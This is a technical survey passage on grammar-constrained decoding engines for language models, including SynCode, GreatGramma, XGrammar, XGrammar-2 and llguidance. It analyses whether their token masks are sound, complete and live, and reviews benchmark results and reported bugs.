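These errors affect correctness as well as speed. Once the model has written `))`, the decoder can no longer produce a valid string. Finished outputs are still valid because SynCode allows the end token only after a complete string. Ugare and colleagues attribute all the remaining syntax errors in its Python and Go output to runs that reached the token limit. A decoder could lose only time to these errors if it checked each sampled token with the parser before keeping it, and sampled again if the parser rejected it.

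Longer sequences would remove the errors at the source, but the table grows too fast. Let $|Q|$ be the number of automaton states, $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, $|\Gamma|$ the number of terminals, and $\alpha$ the number of terminals in a table entry, one fewer than in the accept sequence. The time needed to build the table is proportional to

$$|Q| \cdot |V| \cdot |\Gamma|^{\alpha}.$$

The Python grammar in the experiments has 94 terminals. For a vocabulary of 51,200 tokens, SynCode's table took ten minutes to build and occupied 1.87 gigabytes. By the formula, a third terminal would raise this to roughly 16 hours and 175 gigabytes. If the longest token had ten characters, the condition of Theorem 2 would require about $5 \times 10^{19}$ sequences for each automaton state. SynCode's LR parser, which chooses each action from a table according to its state and the next terminal, is a further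 obstacle. SynCode can read accept sequences of one or two terminals off that table, but Ugare and colleagues note that tables for looking further ahead take extremely large amounts of memory.

An engine could instead block valid tokens. Ugare and colleagues describe Domino, another decoder that precomputes its checks, as admitting only tokens that lie wholly within the terminals the parser has looked at. Such an engine blocks `))` in the example, but with two terminals of lookahead it also blocks the valid token `)*(`. It needs unlimited lookahead to be complete, whereas SynCode is complete with sequences of any length but needs long ones to be sound.

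### One character of lookahead

Ugare and colleagues assume a lexer that looks one character ahead and never goes back over text it has read. Park and colleagues define this property precisely. Suppose the lexer has read a text, produced the terminals $T_1 \dots T_k$ and is left with an unfinished piece $r$. When a valid character $c$ arrives, only two results are possible:

$$(T_1 \dots T_k,\; r \cdot c) \quad \text{or} \quad (T_1 \dots T_k\, T_{k+1},\; c).$$

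Either the unfinished piece grows by one character, or the whole piece becomes a lexeme and $c$ starts the next one.

The assumption makes SynCode fast. Because earlier lexemes never change, the parser can save its state and read only what is new at each step. The remainder also stays short, so the automata process it quickly. The assumption also justifies the table lookup, in which SynCode runs the whole remainder through the first terminal's automaton without checking whether a lexeme might end inside it.

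Ranges in the programming language Rust break this assumption. Rust writes a range as `1..5` and a decimal as `1.5`, so `1.` could be the start of either. If another dot follows, the lexer has to end the number after `1` and treat the first dot as part of the range operator. The lexeme `1` then ends inside the unfinished piece, which neither permitted result allows. For SynCode, the remainder is `1.`, and only the automaton for decimals is still in a live state. The mask therefore blocks a second dot, although `1..` is a viable prefix. This is a false rejection, which Theorem 1 rules out when its assumption holds.

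A lexer that satisfies the assumption can still disagree with the partial match. Suppose a grammar uses `+` both between numbers and as a sign in front of a number, and has a separate operator `++` that may not follow a number. Then `1+ +1` is valid but `1++1` is not, because a longest-match lexer reads `++` as a single operator. SynCode nevertheless admits another `+` after `1+`, because the accept sequence {add, add} is allowed there and `++` matches its two patterns joined together. This sequence is longer than the one-character token, as Theorem 2 requires. Exactness therefore holds only for a language that accepts any valid division of the text into terminals, and that language can be larger than the one the lexer enforces.

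### Composing the tokenizer with the constraint

Koo and colleagues use a finite-state transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads input, and no separate lexer. Their transducer reads tokens and writes characters. It has one central state and a loop for each token. The loop for `11`, for example, reads that token and writes two `1` characters. Composing the transducer with the automaton for a regular expression, which means feeding the output of the first into the second, yields a single automaton that reads tokens directly.

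Koo and colleagues prove that the combined automaton accepts a sequence of tokens if and only if the tokens spell text that matches the regular expression. The proof is short because composition, by definition, applies one machine to the output of the other. They prove the same result for grammars by composing the transducer with a pushdown automaton. Both theorems cover every way of splitting a string into tokens, including those in which a token crosses a lexeme boundary.

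The theorems are about complete sequences, but a mask must work on unfinished ones. At each step, the decoder admits the tokens on the edges that leave the current state. In the earlier toy language of `[1]` and `[11]`, with `]` missing from the vocabulary, the exact mask allows `11` after `[` and can leave the decoder with no valid next token. The combined automaton also has an edge for `11` there, which leads to a dead-end state. If the engine deletes such states, the mask blocks `11` and is live even with the incomplete vocabulary.

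Koo and colleagues only sketch the argument for the decoding loop. Their published algorithm has no step that deletes dead ends, although they list an unspecified optimisation of the combined automaton as a compilation step. Dead ends are simple to find in a finite automaton but harder to find in a pushdown automaton, because a state's ability to reach a valid end may depend on the stack.

The method also requires the grammar to be deterministic. Every finite automaton has an equivalent deterministic version, with at most one move for each input, but some pushdown automata do not. Koo and colleagues' system reports an error when a grammar is not deterministic, and the user has to rewrite it. Deterministic grammars cover the syntax of most programming languages, but without a lexer, the grammar itself must distinguish a `2` that is a whole number from a `2` that starts a decimal.

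The proofs do not cover an extension for patterns that match almost any text. Such a pattern would need an edge for nearly every token, so the system replaces these edges with a single edge that carries a precomputed mask. When a token fits both this edge and an ordinary one, the system follows only one of them, normally the ordinary edge, and discards the other reading. For example, if free text must end with the word `END` and the model generates the token `END` as the start of `ENDING`, the system may block the rest of the word. Koo and colleagues report that the rule works well in practice because users usually place a clear delimiter, such as a line break, after free text.

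In their speed tests on regular expressions, compilation was about 7,000 times faster than in Outlines, taking a few milliseconds rather than tens of seconds for a JSON object. Without constraints, 9 per cent of the responses from a small Gemma model and 65 per cent from a larger one followed the required schema, and with constraints all of them did. This supports the claim that finished outputs are valid, but a mask that wrongly blocked valid tokens could have produced the same result.

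### Terminal sequences for each token

GreatGramma, the decoder of Park and colleagues, keeps the lexer and removes the leftover text that causes SynCode's false acceptances. It also uses a transducer for the tokenizer, but composes it with a lexer that outputs terminals. For each lexer state and token, it records every terminal sequence that can result. Each sequence consists of the terminals completed while reading the token, followed by one that the unfinished text could still become. The sequence is as long as the token requires, so it accounts for every character of the token.

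In an example from Park and colleagues, the terminal B is an `a` followed by one or more `b`s, and C is an `a` followed by one or more `c`s. The grammar requires B and C to alternate, starting with B. After `ab`, the lexer is still inside a B, because more `b`s could follow.

| Token after `ab` | Possible terminal sequences | In the mask |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | BB, BC | yes, because of BC |
| `b` | B | yes |
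| `c` | none | no |
| `ab` | BB | no |
| `ac` | BC | yes |
| `aba` | BBB, BBC | no |

Many tokens produce the same sequences of terminals, so there are fewer sequences than tokens. Park and colleagues call a sequence realizable if at least one token can produce it. SynCode's table instead covers every combination of terminals up to its fixed length, including those that no token can produce.

GreatGramma then sorts the sequences for each parser state into three groups. Some are acceptable without looking deeper in the stack, and Park and colleagues prove that these remain acceptable whatever the stack contains. To find sequences that are never acceptable, they remove all stack operations from the parser. The resulting finite automaton accepts everything the parser could accept with any stack, and usually more, so a sequence it rejects is always invalid. At run time, the engine checks only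 the remaining sequences, which they call context-dependent, against the actual stack.

In the arithmetic example, the token `7` after `(2` gives the sequence {int}, which is always acceptable. The token `)` gives {int, rpar}, which is also always acceptable because the parser's state already shows that a bracket is open. The token `(` gives a number followed by an opening bracket, which is never acceptable. The token `))` gives {int, rpar, rpar}, which is valid only if a second bracket is open further down the stack, so GreatGramma checks the stack and blocks the token here.

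GreatGramma uses the automaton without a stack to rule sequences out. Like SynCode's partial match, this automaton is an over-approximation, so it can accept invalid sequences. Its errors add only computation time because GreatGramma checks the remaining sequences at run time. SynCode adds tokens that pass its partial match directly to the mask.

Park and colleagues measured preprocessing on Go, Java and Python grammars with three vocabularies of 32,000 to 152,000 tokens. GreatGramma took between 25 seconds and a little over four minutes, and SynCode took between 9 and 54 minutes. The geometric mean speed-up was 17.71. GreatGramma then computed each mask in 5 to 32 milliseconds, compared with 47 to 71 for SynCode when its masks did not fail. The timings come from five hand-written programs per grammar. Park and colleagues did not evaluate output quality, arguing that all such decoders produce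 the same masks in theory. This does not hold for SynCode as implemented, because sequences of one or two terminals do not give an exact mask.

The GreatGramma paper says that GreatGramma finds exactly the tokens that can lead to a valid text, but it states no theorem to that effect. Besides the two propositions about the stack, such a theorem would need a condition on the grammar. Suppose a grammar allows either a single number or a number, two plus signs and another number, with `++` again a separate terminal and no spaces permitted. After `1`, the parser accepts a plus sign. But adding the second one produces `++`, which the lexer reads as the wrong terminal, so `1+` has no valid completion. GreatGramma would admit the first plus sign and then no token after it. Ignorable spaces between lexemes, which most programming languages allow, prevent this particular failure.

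GreatGramma also inherits the assumption of one-character lookahead, so it has the same problem with Java's `>>`. Park and colleagues suggest having the lexer produce both readings, one `>>` and two separate `>` signs, and letting the parser choose. Their tests did not cover this problem because their Java grammar has no generic types.

### Several lexer hypotheses at once

*Weave of Formal Thought* (Bouayad, 2026) describes an engine that can track more than one reading of the text at once. It is based on Tree-sitter, a parsing system that code editors use to update syntax trees while a programmer types. Tree-sitter uses a generalised LR parser. Where the grammar permits two actions, the parser splits its stack, follows both, and merges the stacks if they reach the same state.

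Bouayad extends this from parsing to lexing. If the text stops in the middle of a possible lexeme, the engine stores the lexer's state as one hypothesis. As a second hypothesis, it can end the lexeme at the last point where it was complete and continue parsing from there. After `1.` in Rust, the first hypothesis would be that the rest of a decimal is still to come, and the second that `1` is finished and the dot starts a range operator. The lexer also matches only terminals that the parser can use at that point. Where the grammar allows a closing angle bracket but no right shift, the lexer would read `>>` as two brackets.

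To test a token, the engine saves its hypotheses, feeds in the token's characters and checks whether any hypothesis remains. If none does, it restores the saved state and tries another token. Bouayad claims that this procedure is sound and complete for the full Tree-sitter specification, under "standard well-formedness assumptions on the grammar".

Bouayad gives no proof of this claim and does not spell out its assumptions. The experiments measure how well a language model predicts code after a new kind of training, not whether the engine's masks are correct, and Bouayad leaves connecting the engine to that model for future work. He also names an exception to completeness. Where the grammar allows certain keywords but not ordinary names, a text may end partway through something that could now only be a name. The engine then drops the hypothesis at once, although in some languages an earlier,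 shorter reading could still turn out to be right. Bouayad calls this an over-approximation of the filter. It blocks tokens, so any error it causes is a false rejection. He expects no such errors in most programming languages and very few in the rest.

Scanners can make the engine unsound. Tree-sitter grammars can include scanners written in C for things that regular expressions cannot describe, such as Python's indentation. When a scanner tries to read a character that the model has not yet written, the engine pauses it and counts it as a surviving hypothesis. But a scanner may read several characters before it reports failure, and until then the engine can admit tokens that have no valid continuation. No algorithm can decide for every C program whether some further input would make it succeed. The engine can therefore be sound only for scanners that meet some extra condition, such as failing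 as soon as success becomes impossible.

### Between a proof and a running decoder

A theorem about an algorithm applies to a program only if the program implements the algorithm correctly. Park and colleagues found that SynCode blocked valid tokens on the Go grammar with all three vocabularies, which Theorem 1 rules out. They suspect that the fixed bound on the number of terminals is the cause. By Theorem 1, however, such a bound can only make the mask admit too many tokens, so the fault probably lies in the code or in a feature of the grammar that breaks the theorem's assumptions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their own program is free of bugs either, but they say its length of 900 lines makes it easier to test.

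The proofs also take the grammar or regular expression as given. Koo and colleagues' theorems do not cover the separate tools they wrote to translate JSON schemas into regular expressions. For JSON without a schema, one of their options limits how deeply objects and arrays may nest, which makes the language regular. An exact mask for the resulting expression blocks every document that nests more deeply than the limit. The Python grammar that Ugare and colleagues used leaves out lambda functions, so even an exact mask for it would reject valid Python programs that contain them.

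Ugare et al., Park et al. and Koo et al. all treat a token as a string of characters. Real vocabularies also contain single-byte tokens. UTF-8, the usual encoding of text, represents `é` with two bytes and most emoji with four, so a token may hold only part of a character. Bouayad's engine converts tokens to characters before lexing them, and he lists lexing by bytes as future work.

The proofs still apply if the alphabet consists of bytes, provided their assumptions hold for bytes. The programming language Julia, for example, allows `é` in names and uses `÷` as an operator. One character of lookahead is enough to tell whether a name continues with `é` or ends before `÷`. But in UTF-8 both characters begin with the same byte, so a lexer that looks only one byte ahead cannot distinguish them.

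## How XGrammar handles tokens that depend on the parser's stack

XGrammar avoids the problem with `é` and `÷` because it reads text byte by byte and has no separate lexer. After the shared first byte, it keeps both characters possible until the second byte rules one out. According to its package page, XGrammar is the default engine for constrained decoding in most programs that serve language models, including vLLM and SGLang.

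### A pushdown automaton over bytes

*XGrammar* describes an engine that turns each rule of a grammar into a small automaton. Some edges carry a byte, and others carry the name of another rule. When the parser follows an edge with a rule name, it pushes the return position onto the stack and moves to the start of that rule. At the end of the rule, it pops that position and continues from there.

A simplified JSON grammar, without numbers, spaces or escape sequences, needs four rules:

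```
value  → string | array | object
array  → [ value (, value)* ]
object → { string : value (, string : value)* }
string → " char* "
```

The star means zero or more repetitions, and char stands for any character except a quotation mark, a backslash or a control character such as a line break. Between the quotation marks, the parser is at the same position in the string rule wherever the string occurs. Only the stack records what encloses the string. After `["ab`, the stack holds a position in the array rule, and after `{"k":"ab`, it holds a position in the object rule.

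When a text can be parsed in several ways, as with Rust's `1..5` and Java's `>>`, the parser keeps a stack for each and drops those that fail. It has no longest-match rule, so if a grammar makes spaces optional, it can read `returnx` as the keyword `return` followed by the name `x`. As with SynCode, the masks may therefore be exact for a larger language than a compiler accepts.

### Accepted, rejected and context-dependent tokens

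Before the model runs, XGrammar tests every token from each position in the rules without knowing what lies further down the stack. It accepts a token if the parser can read the whole token without continuing past the end of the current rule, and rejects it if every reading fails before the rule ends. The remaining tokens, for which at least one reading reaches the end of the rule with bytes left over, are context-dependent.

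The table shows the result of this test for the position inside a string and compares it with three actual texts. In the third text, the string is an object's field name.

| Token | Result of the test | After `["ab` | After `{"k":"ab` | After `{"ab` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cd` | accepted | valid | valid | valid |
| `"` | accepted | valid | valid | valid |
| line break | rejected | invalid | invalid | invalid |
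| `"}` | context-dependent | invalid | valid | invalid |
| `"]` | context-dependent | valid | invalid | invalid |
| `":` | context-dependent | invalid | invalid | valid |
| `","` | context-dependent | valid | valid | invalid |
| `"a` | context-dependent | invalid | invalid | invalid |

A token rejected at a given position in a rule is invalid there whatever the stack contains. The parser uses the stack entries below the current rule only after that rule ends, and every way of parsing a rejected token fails before then. If the parser is following several stacks, another stack may still allow the token, so the engine blocks it only if every stack rejects it.

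An acceptance is correct as long as every open rule can still be completed. Once a token is accepted, the open rules are the current one, any rules the token has opened, and those waiting further down the stack. If all of these can be completed, the decoder can do so one at a time, from the top of the stack down. The bytes it writes form the string $y$ that the definition of the exact mask requires, so the token is valid with every stack.

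For context-dependent tokens, the test settles nothing, so XGrammar has to check them against the actual stack.

### Rules that can never finish

Some grammars break the condition for early acceptance. Suppose a JSON schema describes an object with one required field, `next`, which must contain another object of the same kind. As a rule, this is

```
node → {"next": node }
```

No finite text satisfies the node rule, because every object must contain another. If a grammar allows either a string or a node, its language therefore contains only the strings. The parser can still read `{`, since the node rule begins with it, so a test that checks only whether the parser can continue will accept the token. The decoder then writes `{"next":{"next":` and so on until it reaches its length limit. The mask never becomes empty, but after the first brace the decoder can no longer complete a valid output.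 Accepting `{` therefore violates both soundness and liveness.

*XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the engine's successor, and its formal definition of accepted tokens has this gap. The definition requires only that some parser state remains after the token's last byte, not that the open rules can end. The always-acceptable sequences in GreatGramma depend on the same condition.

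A grammar compiler can remove the gap before it builds any masks. It first marks every rule that can produce text without using another rule. It then repeatedly marks rules that can produce text using only marked rules, until it finds no more. The unmarked rules can never finish, so the compiler deletes them, along with every position from which the parser could continue only through one of them. The grammar still accepts the same strings, and a parser that can continue can now always finish.

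### Context expansion

The token `"a` is context-dependent in the table even though it is invalid in all three texts. In this grammar, only a comma, a colon, a closing bracket, a closing brace or the end of the document can follow a string, so checking `"a` against the stack at every step would waste time.

XGrammar therefore looks up every place in the grammar that refers to the string rule and collects what can follow it. If a token's leftover text fits none of these continuations, XGrammar rejects the token in advance. XGrammar calls this step context expansion. It rejects the token `"a`, while `"}` remains context-dependent because a closing brace can follow a string in an object.

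The collected set is an over-approximation because the algorithm stops at any reference to another rule and accepts any text after that point. For example, in the token `",a`, the comma can follow a string in an array. The array rule then refers to the value rule, so the algorithm stops without checking whether a value can begin with `a`. The token stays context-dependent, and the engine has to reject it at run time because no value in this grammar begins with `a`.

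To see why this cannot block a valid token, let $N_s(R)$ be the set of texts that can follow the end of rule $R$ when the stack below it is $s$, and let $F(R)$ be the set that context expansion uses. Because the algorithm looks at every reference to $R$ and never excludes text it has not examined,

$$N_s(R) \subseteq F(R) \quad \text{for every stack } s.$$

Suppose a context-dependent token is valid with some stack $s$. Then one of its readings ends the rule $R$ with leftover text $w$ in $N_s(R)$. By the inclusion, $w$ is also in $F(R)$, so XGrammar does not reject the token in advance. If $F(R)$ is larger than necessary, the engine only checks more tokens. If $F(R)$ lacks a continuation that some stack allows, the engine may reject a valid token in advance and never test it again.

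Membership in $F(R)$ is not enough to accept a token early. For strings, $F(R)$ contains `}` because it can follow a string in an object, but `}` is invalid after a string in an array.

For JSON and a Llama 3.1 vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, *XGrammar* reports 1,134 context-dependent tokens, less than 1 per cent of the vocabulary. Context expansion reduces this number to 120.

### The check at run time

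XGrammar stores the results in an adaptive token mask cache. A row of bits for 128,000 tokens takes 16 kilobytes at each position. A list of rejected tokens is shorter where most tokens are accepted, as inside a string, and a list of accepted tokens is shorter where only a few can come next. The cache uses whichever form takes the least space, which doesn't change the mask.

At each step, the engine looks up the results for the position at the top of every stack. It admits each token that at least one of these positions accepts. If none accepts a token but the token is context-dependent for some stacks, the engine runs the token's bytes through those stacks and admits it if any parse is still possible. It blocks all other tokens.

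Suppose the text so far is `{"k":["ab`, which ends in an unfinished string inside an array inside an object. The token `"]}` is valid because the parser can close the string and return to the array, close the array and return to the object, then close the object. The token `"}` is invalid because closing the string returns the parser to the array, where a closing brace cannot come next.

Each of these tests changes the stack, and the next one must start from the original. Copying the whole stack for every token would be slow, so XGrammar uses a persistent stack, which it stores as a tree. Each entry points to the entry below it, and a stack is a pointer to its top entry. To remove an entry, the parser moves the pointer down one place without erasing anything. To add one, it creates a new entry that points to the current top. After a test, the engine rolls back by returning to the saved pointer.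 Several stacks can also share their lower entries, which matters because a parser may have to maintain dozens of stacks at once, according to *Achieving Efficient Flexible Portable Structured Generation with XGrammar* (2024) from MLC, the open-source project that develops the engine.

Rollback also saves work between tokens that start with the same characters. In alphabetical order, `"]` comes just before `"]}`, so the parser can keep its state after the bracket and read only the extra brace.

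*XGrammar* reports that all these steps together bring mask times below 40 microseconds for JSON, well within the time a decoder has for each mask. The speedup does not reduce accuracy. If every rule can finish, the accepted tokens are valid, the rejected ones are invalid, and the run-time check decides the rest correctly by the same argument. If the engine also admits the end token exactly when the text is complete, the mask is exact for the compiled grammar.

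### What XGrammar-2 changed

Precomputing masks for every position suits a server that uses the same grammar for many requests. It is less suitable for tool calling, because each request may offer a different set of tools, each with its own JSON schema. Li and colleagues measured how often requests could reuse a complete grammar in two sets of 100 requests. When all requests offered the same tools, 99 per cent could. When each request offered 500 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908, none could, although the grammars shared over 95 per cent of their parts.

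XGrammar-2, which Li and colleagues published in January 2026, first replaces the pushdown automaton with an Earley parser. With a pushdown automaton, the number of parser states can grow exponentially if a text has many readings. An Earley parser avoids this by recording a set of entries after each byte. Each entry contains a rule, the position reached in it and the point in the text where the rule began. Readings that lead to the same entry share it from then on. The starting points replace the stack. When a rule ends, the parser goes back to the entries recorded where it began and continues the rules that were waiting for it. XGrammar-2 keeps the three groups of tokens and checks the context-dependent ones against the recorded entries.

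XGrammar-2 also reuses results between grammars. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the structure of a rule and of the rules it refers to, and looks for results stored under that code. Li and colleagues acknowledge that identical structures can receive different codes, which only wastes time because the engine recomputes the results. They also write that equal codes imply equal structures, which holds only if the hash function never gives different structures the same code. Such a collision would be very unlikely with a good hash function, but it could produce a wrong mask.

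Results that rely on context expansion may be wrong for another grammar, even if it has the same rule. In a grammar where strings occur only in arrays, XGrammar can reject `"}` in advance. If a second grammar has the same string rule but also allows strings in objects, reusing that rejection would block a valid token. XGrammar-2 reuses all results only if both grammars have the same conditions on what may follow the rule. Otherwise, it rechecks the context-dependent tokens and any tokens whose results depended on the first grammar's conditions.

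Two further changes reduce the number of masks XGrammar-2 prepares. With just-in-time compilation, it computes most masks only when the parser first reaches a position. It also compresses repetitions. If a string may have up to 1,000 characters, a direct translation creates a separate position for each length, each needing its own mask. XGrammar-2 instead uses one position with a counter, which it consults when checking tokens that might exceed the limit.

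Li and colleagues added the changes one at a time and measured their effect on about 11,000 schemas from *JSONSchemaBench*.

| Version | Preparation per schema | Time per mask |
|---|---|---|
| Earley parser, all masks in advance | 4,960 ms | 45.5 µs |
| With just-in-time compilation | 612 ms | 722 µs |
| With reuse between grammars | 535 ms | 334 µs |
| With compressed repetitions | 5.4 ms | 126 µs |

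The final version prepares a schema about 900 times faster than the first but takes almost three times as long for each mask. For tool calls in the Llama models' format, where many masks are already cached, each mask took about 13 microseconds on average and 76 at most.

Li and colleagues also used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard to test whether tool calls follow their schemas. Without constraints, between 22 and 67 per cent did, depending on the model, and with XGrammar-2 all did. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), the project's announcement, presents this as 100 per cent schema accuracy. The result is good evidence that finished calls were valid for the schemas in this test but, like Koo and colleagues' experiment, provides little evidence about false rejections.

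### The cost of exact checks on large grammars

JSON has a small grammar in which a few characters show what may come next. Programming languages are harder to parse, and the run-time checks take longer. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) measures XGrammar-2 on C++ and Bython, a variant of Python that uses braces and semicolons instead of indentation. The tests used three models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, one GPU, and 16 processor threads for the engine.

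With one request at a time, constrained generation took 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as unconstrained generation for C++, and 7 to 9 times as long for Bython. The smallest model needed 12.6 seconds per Bython task instead of 1.4. The slowdown grew when the server batched requests, because the whole batch waits for the slowest mask. In batches of eight, C++ took about 3 to 7 times as long. For Bython, two of the models took about 180 and 220 times as long, and the third had not finished after 24 hours. None of the three finished Bython in batches of 16.

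Even for JSON, the speed depends on how well the precomputed results fit the schema. The developers of llguidance, a competing engine, found that XGrammar produced half of the masks they tested in less than 8 microseconds, but masks took tens or hundreds of milliseconds where the precomputation did not fit. These figures are for the original XGrammar's precomputation method and may not apply to XGrammar-2.

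Sullivan and Koller reduce the cost without approximating the mask. In the simplified JSON grammar, letters occur only inside strings, so `cd` and `xyz` are valid in exactly the same places. An engine needs to test only one of them. In general, two tokens $t$ and $u$ are interchangeable in a language $L$ if

$$w \cdot t \cdot z \in L \iff w \cdot u \cdot z \in L \quad \text{for all strings } w \text{ and } z.$$

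The program CFGzip sorts the vocabulary into classes of interchangeable tokens before decoding begins. The engine tests one token from each class, and CFGzip copies the result to the others. CFGzip reduces a Llama vocabulary of 128,256 tokens to about 3,100 classes for C++, 2,000 for Bython and, on average, 255 for a JSON schema.

No algorithm can decide for every context-free grammar whether two tokens are interchangeable, so CFGzip uses a stricter test. For each token, it computes which stack entries the parser could remove while reading the token and which entries it could leave in their place. Sullivan and Koller prove that two tokens with identical results are interchangeable. The test can put some interchangeable tokens in separate classes, and the engine then does more checks than necessary. The proof rules out the opposite error, in which tokens that are not interchangeable share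 a class and at least one of them gets the wrong result at some point.

With CFGzip, the smallest model needed 1.8 seconds per Bython task instead of 12.6. In batches of eight, the time fell from 44.5 seconds to 0.6, which is still more than twice the unconstrained time. Sullivan and Koller say the outputs are guaranteed to be byte-identical to the original engine's. However, their proof concerns the language, so it supports this guarantee only if the engine computes exact masks. A buggy engine might treat two interchangeable tokens differently, and CFGzip would then give both the result for the token that represents their class.

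### Errors from the schema converter

A separate converter turns a user's JSON schema into the grammar that XGrammar's automaton follows, and the mask doesn't enforce any requirement the converter leaves out. For example, the keyword `uniqueItems` requires all elements of an array to be different. If the converter ignores it, even an exact mask for the resulting grammar allows `["a","a"]`.

vLLM's *backend xgrammar* contains a function that looks for keywords XGrammar does not support. Besides `uniqueItems`, the list includes `multipleOf`, which requires a number to be divisible by another, and `contains`, `minContains` and `maxContains`, which require some of an array's elements to match a given description. With this function, vLLM can recognise such a schema before any decoding starts. An application that uses XGrammar directly needs a similar check of its own.

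Some supported keywords have also had errors. The notes for a preview of XGrammar 0.2.6 list corrections to `minLength`, `maxLength` and `pattern`, which requires a string to match a regular expression. According to these notes, `\d`, which stands for a digit, now matches only 0 to 9 in JSON schemas, as the standard requires, and not digits from other scripts. The notes for the final version add corrections to `prefixItems`, which describes array elements by position, and to the treatment of carriage returns as white space. These errors affect which strings the grammar allows.

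### Confirmed errors in the masks

Other corrections concern the masks themselves. Most come from a second preview of XGrammar 0.2.6, and two are from the first preview and an older release whose notes NewReleases reposted. It is rarely clear from the brief notes whether an error admitted invalid tokens or blocked valid ones, so the second column of the table gives the property each error violated or could have violated.

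| Corrected error | Property affected |
|---|---|
| Some masks ignored a rule's own condition on what may follow it (#867) | Probably soundness, since the condition excludes tokens |
| Masks computed on first use lost the record of tokens that cross the end of a rule (#867) | Completeness if the engine then blocked those tokens, soundness if it admitted them |
| The cache used a wrong key, and parts of the engine shared or read data incorrectly (#855) | Either, since a position could receive a mask meant for another |
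| Masks inside JSON strings were wrong (#856) | Not stated |
| String patterns lost their data on repetitions (#863) | Either, depending on whether the lost data made the limit too loose or too strict |
| Repetition of an item that can be empty, and incomplete three-byte characters (first preview) | Not stated |
| The analysis of what may follow a rule was wrong (#401) | Completeness if it missed a continuation; only speed if it included too many |

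None of these entries directly describes a liveness failure, though any false acceptances among them could also have left the decoder stuck. Several of the errors involve the caching and just-in-time compilation that make XGrammar-2 fast. In one part of the mask computation, the second preview also replaces what its notes call "shape heuristics" with correctness proofs. This suggests that the engine had previously used rules of thumb to decide some tokens early, though the notes do not report a wrong mask as the reason for the change. Release notes cannot show how often such errors affected users; measuring that requires tests over many schemas.

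Users have also reported runs that never end, and these do not always indicate a wrong mask. According to a comment in vLLM's *xgrammar decoding*, models can produce endless white space with XGrammar. JSON allows any amount of white space between its elements, so the mask can be live while the model keeps generating spaces. vLLM offers a setting that forbids free white space, and XGrammar 0.1.25 added a limit on it in JSON output. Both make the grammar narrower than the JSON standard, so the masks block some valid documents but make the run more likely to end.

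A more serious report, *tool_choice*, comes from a user who required the model GLM-5.2 to call a tool through vLLM 0.24.0. Some requests crashed and others ran until the user's program timed out. The user suspects the cause is a special token that the grammar for tool calls does not include, probably one that marks the model's reasoning, but the developers have not confirmed this. A correctly applied mask would give such a token zero probability, so if the user is right, the fault may be in the connection between vLLM and XGrammar.

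## How llguidance divides the work between lexer and parser

llguidance has no cache of masks for positions in the grammar, unlike XGrammar. It computes almost every mask while the model runs, and it is fast enough because a lexer does most of the work. Microsoft Research developed the engine between 2023 and 2025, and LLGuidance reports that OpenAI had adopted it for JSON schemas by May 2025. IBM's *llguidance-1.7.5 metadata and description*, a copy of the project's README, defines the mask as the set of tokens that "can lead to a valid string". That is the definition of the exact mask. The developers describe their algorithms without proving that the result is exact, so whether it is depends on the details of those algorithms and of the source code.

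### The walk over the token tree

In llguidance's tree of tokens, each step down adds one byte. The project's toktrie library walks the tree and tests each byte against the constraint. If the byte is valid, the library continues to the longer tokens below it. If not, it skips them all. On the way back up, it removes the tested bytes.

The toy language of `[1]` and `[11]` shows how the lexer and parser share this work. Suppose its grammar has three terminals: an opening bracket, a closing bracket and a number, which is either `1` or `11`. After the text `[1`, the walk tests six bytes.

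| Token tested | Lexer | Parser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | The number ends and `[` starts a new lexeme | Only `]` may follow a number | blocked |
| `1` | The number becomes `11`, which cannot grow, so it ends | A number may stand here | admitted |
| `11` | The second `1` starts a new lexeme | Only `]` may follow a number | blocked |
| `1]` | `]` starts a new lexeme | `]` may follow a number | admitted |
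| `]` | The number ends and `]` starts a new lexeme | `]` may follow a number | admitted |
| `]]` | The second `]` starts a new lexeme | Nothing may follow | blocked |

The resulting mask is exact. Every row involves the parser because the lexemes of this language are so short. Inside a JSON string, by contrast, most tokens only make the string longer, and the lexer can admit them without the parser. Only a token containing a quotation mark ends the lexeme and needs the parser. LLGuidance reports that 0.1 to 1 per cent of token checks involve the parser.

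llguidance uses an Earley parser, as XGrammar-2 does, but it records a set of entries, called a row, after each lexeme and not after each byte. During the walk, many tokens end the same kind of lexeme. After the digit `1` in a JSON array, for example, the tokens `2,` and `3,` both end a number. When the walk backs out of the first token, the engine keeps the parser's row in memory and uses it again if the next token produces the same lexeme. A row depends only on the rows before it and on the new lexeme, so this saves time without changing the mask.

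### A lexer built from derivatives

The lexer has to know, after every byte, which terminals the current lexeme could still become. It finds out with derivatives of regular expressions. The derivative of a pattern $R$ with respect to a byte $c$ describes what must still follow once $c$ has appeared:

$$d(c, R) = \{\, s : c \cdot s \in R \,\}.$$

For the pattern `[ab][cd]`, which matches an `a` or `b` followed by a `c` or `d`, the derivative with respect to `a` is `[cd]`. The derivative with respect to `c` is the empty set, because no match begins with `c`. If a derivative matches the empty string, the text read so far is already a complete lexeme.

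A lexer state is a list of terminals, each with the part of its pattern still to match. To read a byte, the lexer takes the derivative of every pattern in the list and drops the terminals whose derivative can no longer match anything. The derivre library, which computes the derivatives, also supports intersections and negations of patterns. The lexer creates each state only when it first needs it and stores each transition in a table, so most steps of the walk are a single lookup.

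The intersection of two patterns can be empty even when neither pattern is. Combining the masks of the toy language and the second language, which contains `[1]` and `[111]`, left the decoder stuck after `[11`. Suppose a grammar instead defines a single terminal as the intersection of the two patterns. After `[1`, the first pattern still needs `]` or `1]`, and the second needs `]` or `11]`. If the next byte were `1`, the first would need `]` and the second `1]`, and no text can satisfy both. The lexer in version 1.7.6 of LLGuidance tests every new derivative for emptiness, so it blocks the `1`. Within a single lexeme, it therefore has the prefix property that Mündler and colleagues require.

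The parser also limits what the lexer can match. After each row, the engine works out which terminals the grammar allows next and starts the lexer with only those. This solves the problem with Java's `List<List<T>>`. As long as the grammar does not allow a right shift at the end of a type, the lexer reads `>>` as two closing brackets.

The same rule can make the engine more permissive than a compiler. In the earlier grammar where `++` may not follow a number, an ordinary longest-match lexer rejects `1++1`. llguidance does not look for `++` after a number, so it reads the first `+` as addition and the second as a sign, and accepts the text.

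### Greedy and lazy terminals

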